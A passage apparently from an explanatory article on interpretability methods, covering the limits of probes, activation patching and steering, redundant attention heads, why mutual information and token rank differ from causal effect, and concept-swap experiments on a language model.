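A probe along the direction (1, 1, 0) identifies the country perfectly, because a does. Replacing the Italian state's component along this direction with the French state's changes the Italian state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). This raises c + 2b from −1 to 1, so the answer changes to "Paris". The probe and the patch both succeed, yet in ordinary runs the model uses only c. The patch works because it gives b a value that it never has in real text.

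A failed intervention is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two attention heads each copy "Japan" to the last position, and later layers need only one copy to produce "yen". Removing either copy alone wouldn't change the output, but removing both would. Lincroft and colleagues explain that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but it may also have been encoded in both places. To find such backups, researchers have to change several states together, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

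Patching and steering mainly show that a state or direction is enough to change the model's output. In the example from Lincroft and colleagues, the state at "Tower" was enough to make the model place the Colosseum in Paris, but this doesn't prove that the model needs that state to complete a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. A function vector shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but the model may never produce that direction on prompts without worked examples. The evidence that the model normally uses a concept is stronger when the concept appears without intervention, removing it makes the answer worse, and a replacement of ordinary size changes the answer in the predicted way. The spider experiments come close to meeting these conditions, although about 30% of the swaps on Sonnet 4.5 didn't bring the expected answer to first place.

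### Why bits and ranks don't measure causal effect

Mutual information depends on how well a state distinguishes the values of a concept, while a causal effect depends on what later layers do with the state. Suppose a state has two entries that are each +1 or −1. The first always matches a yes/no concept and the second matches it 90% of the time, so on a balanced collection their mutual information with the concept is 1 bit and 0.53 bits. If later layers ignore the first entry and multiply the second by 4 to get the logit difference between "yes" and "no", flipping the first has no effect, while flipping the second changes the difference by 8.

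Multiplying all of an entry's values by ten leaves the mutual information unchanged but makes the entry's effect on a later linear layer ten times as large.

A token's rank depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. "Spider" may rank first with a score of 5 because every other token scores below 4, or third with a score of 8 because two tokens score 9. The state in the second case contains more of the "spider" direction, so removing that direction could have a larger effect despite the lower rank. The Jacobian lens's scores also reflect average effects over many texts, so the next layers may not respond to the concept at all in the current prompt, as with "Spanish" when the model continued the passage.

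Readouts can still help researchers choose where to intervene. Gurnee and colleagues made 192 swaps between countries, months, animals or number words, testing the same swap on several questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best when the original concept's direction was strongly present in the hidden state. They were most reliable for countries and worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens.
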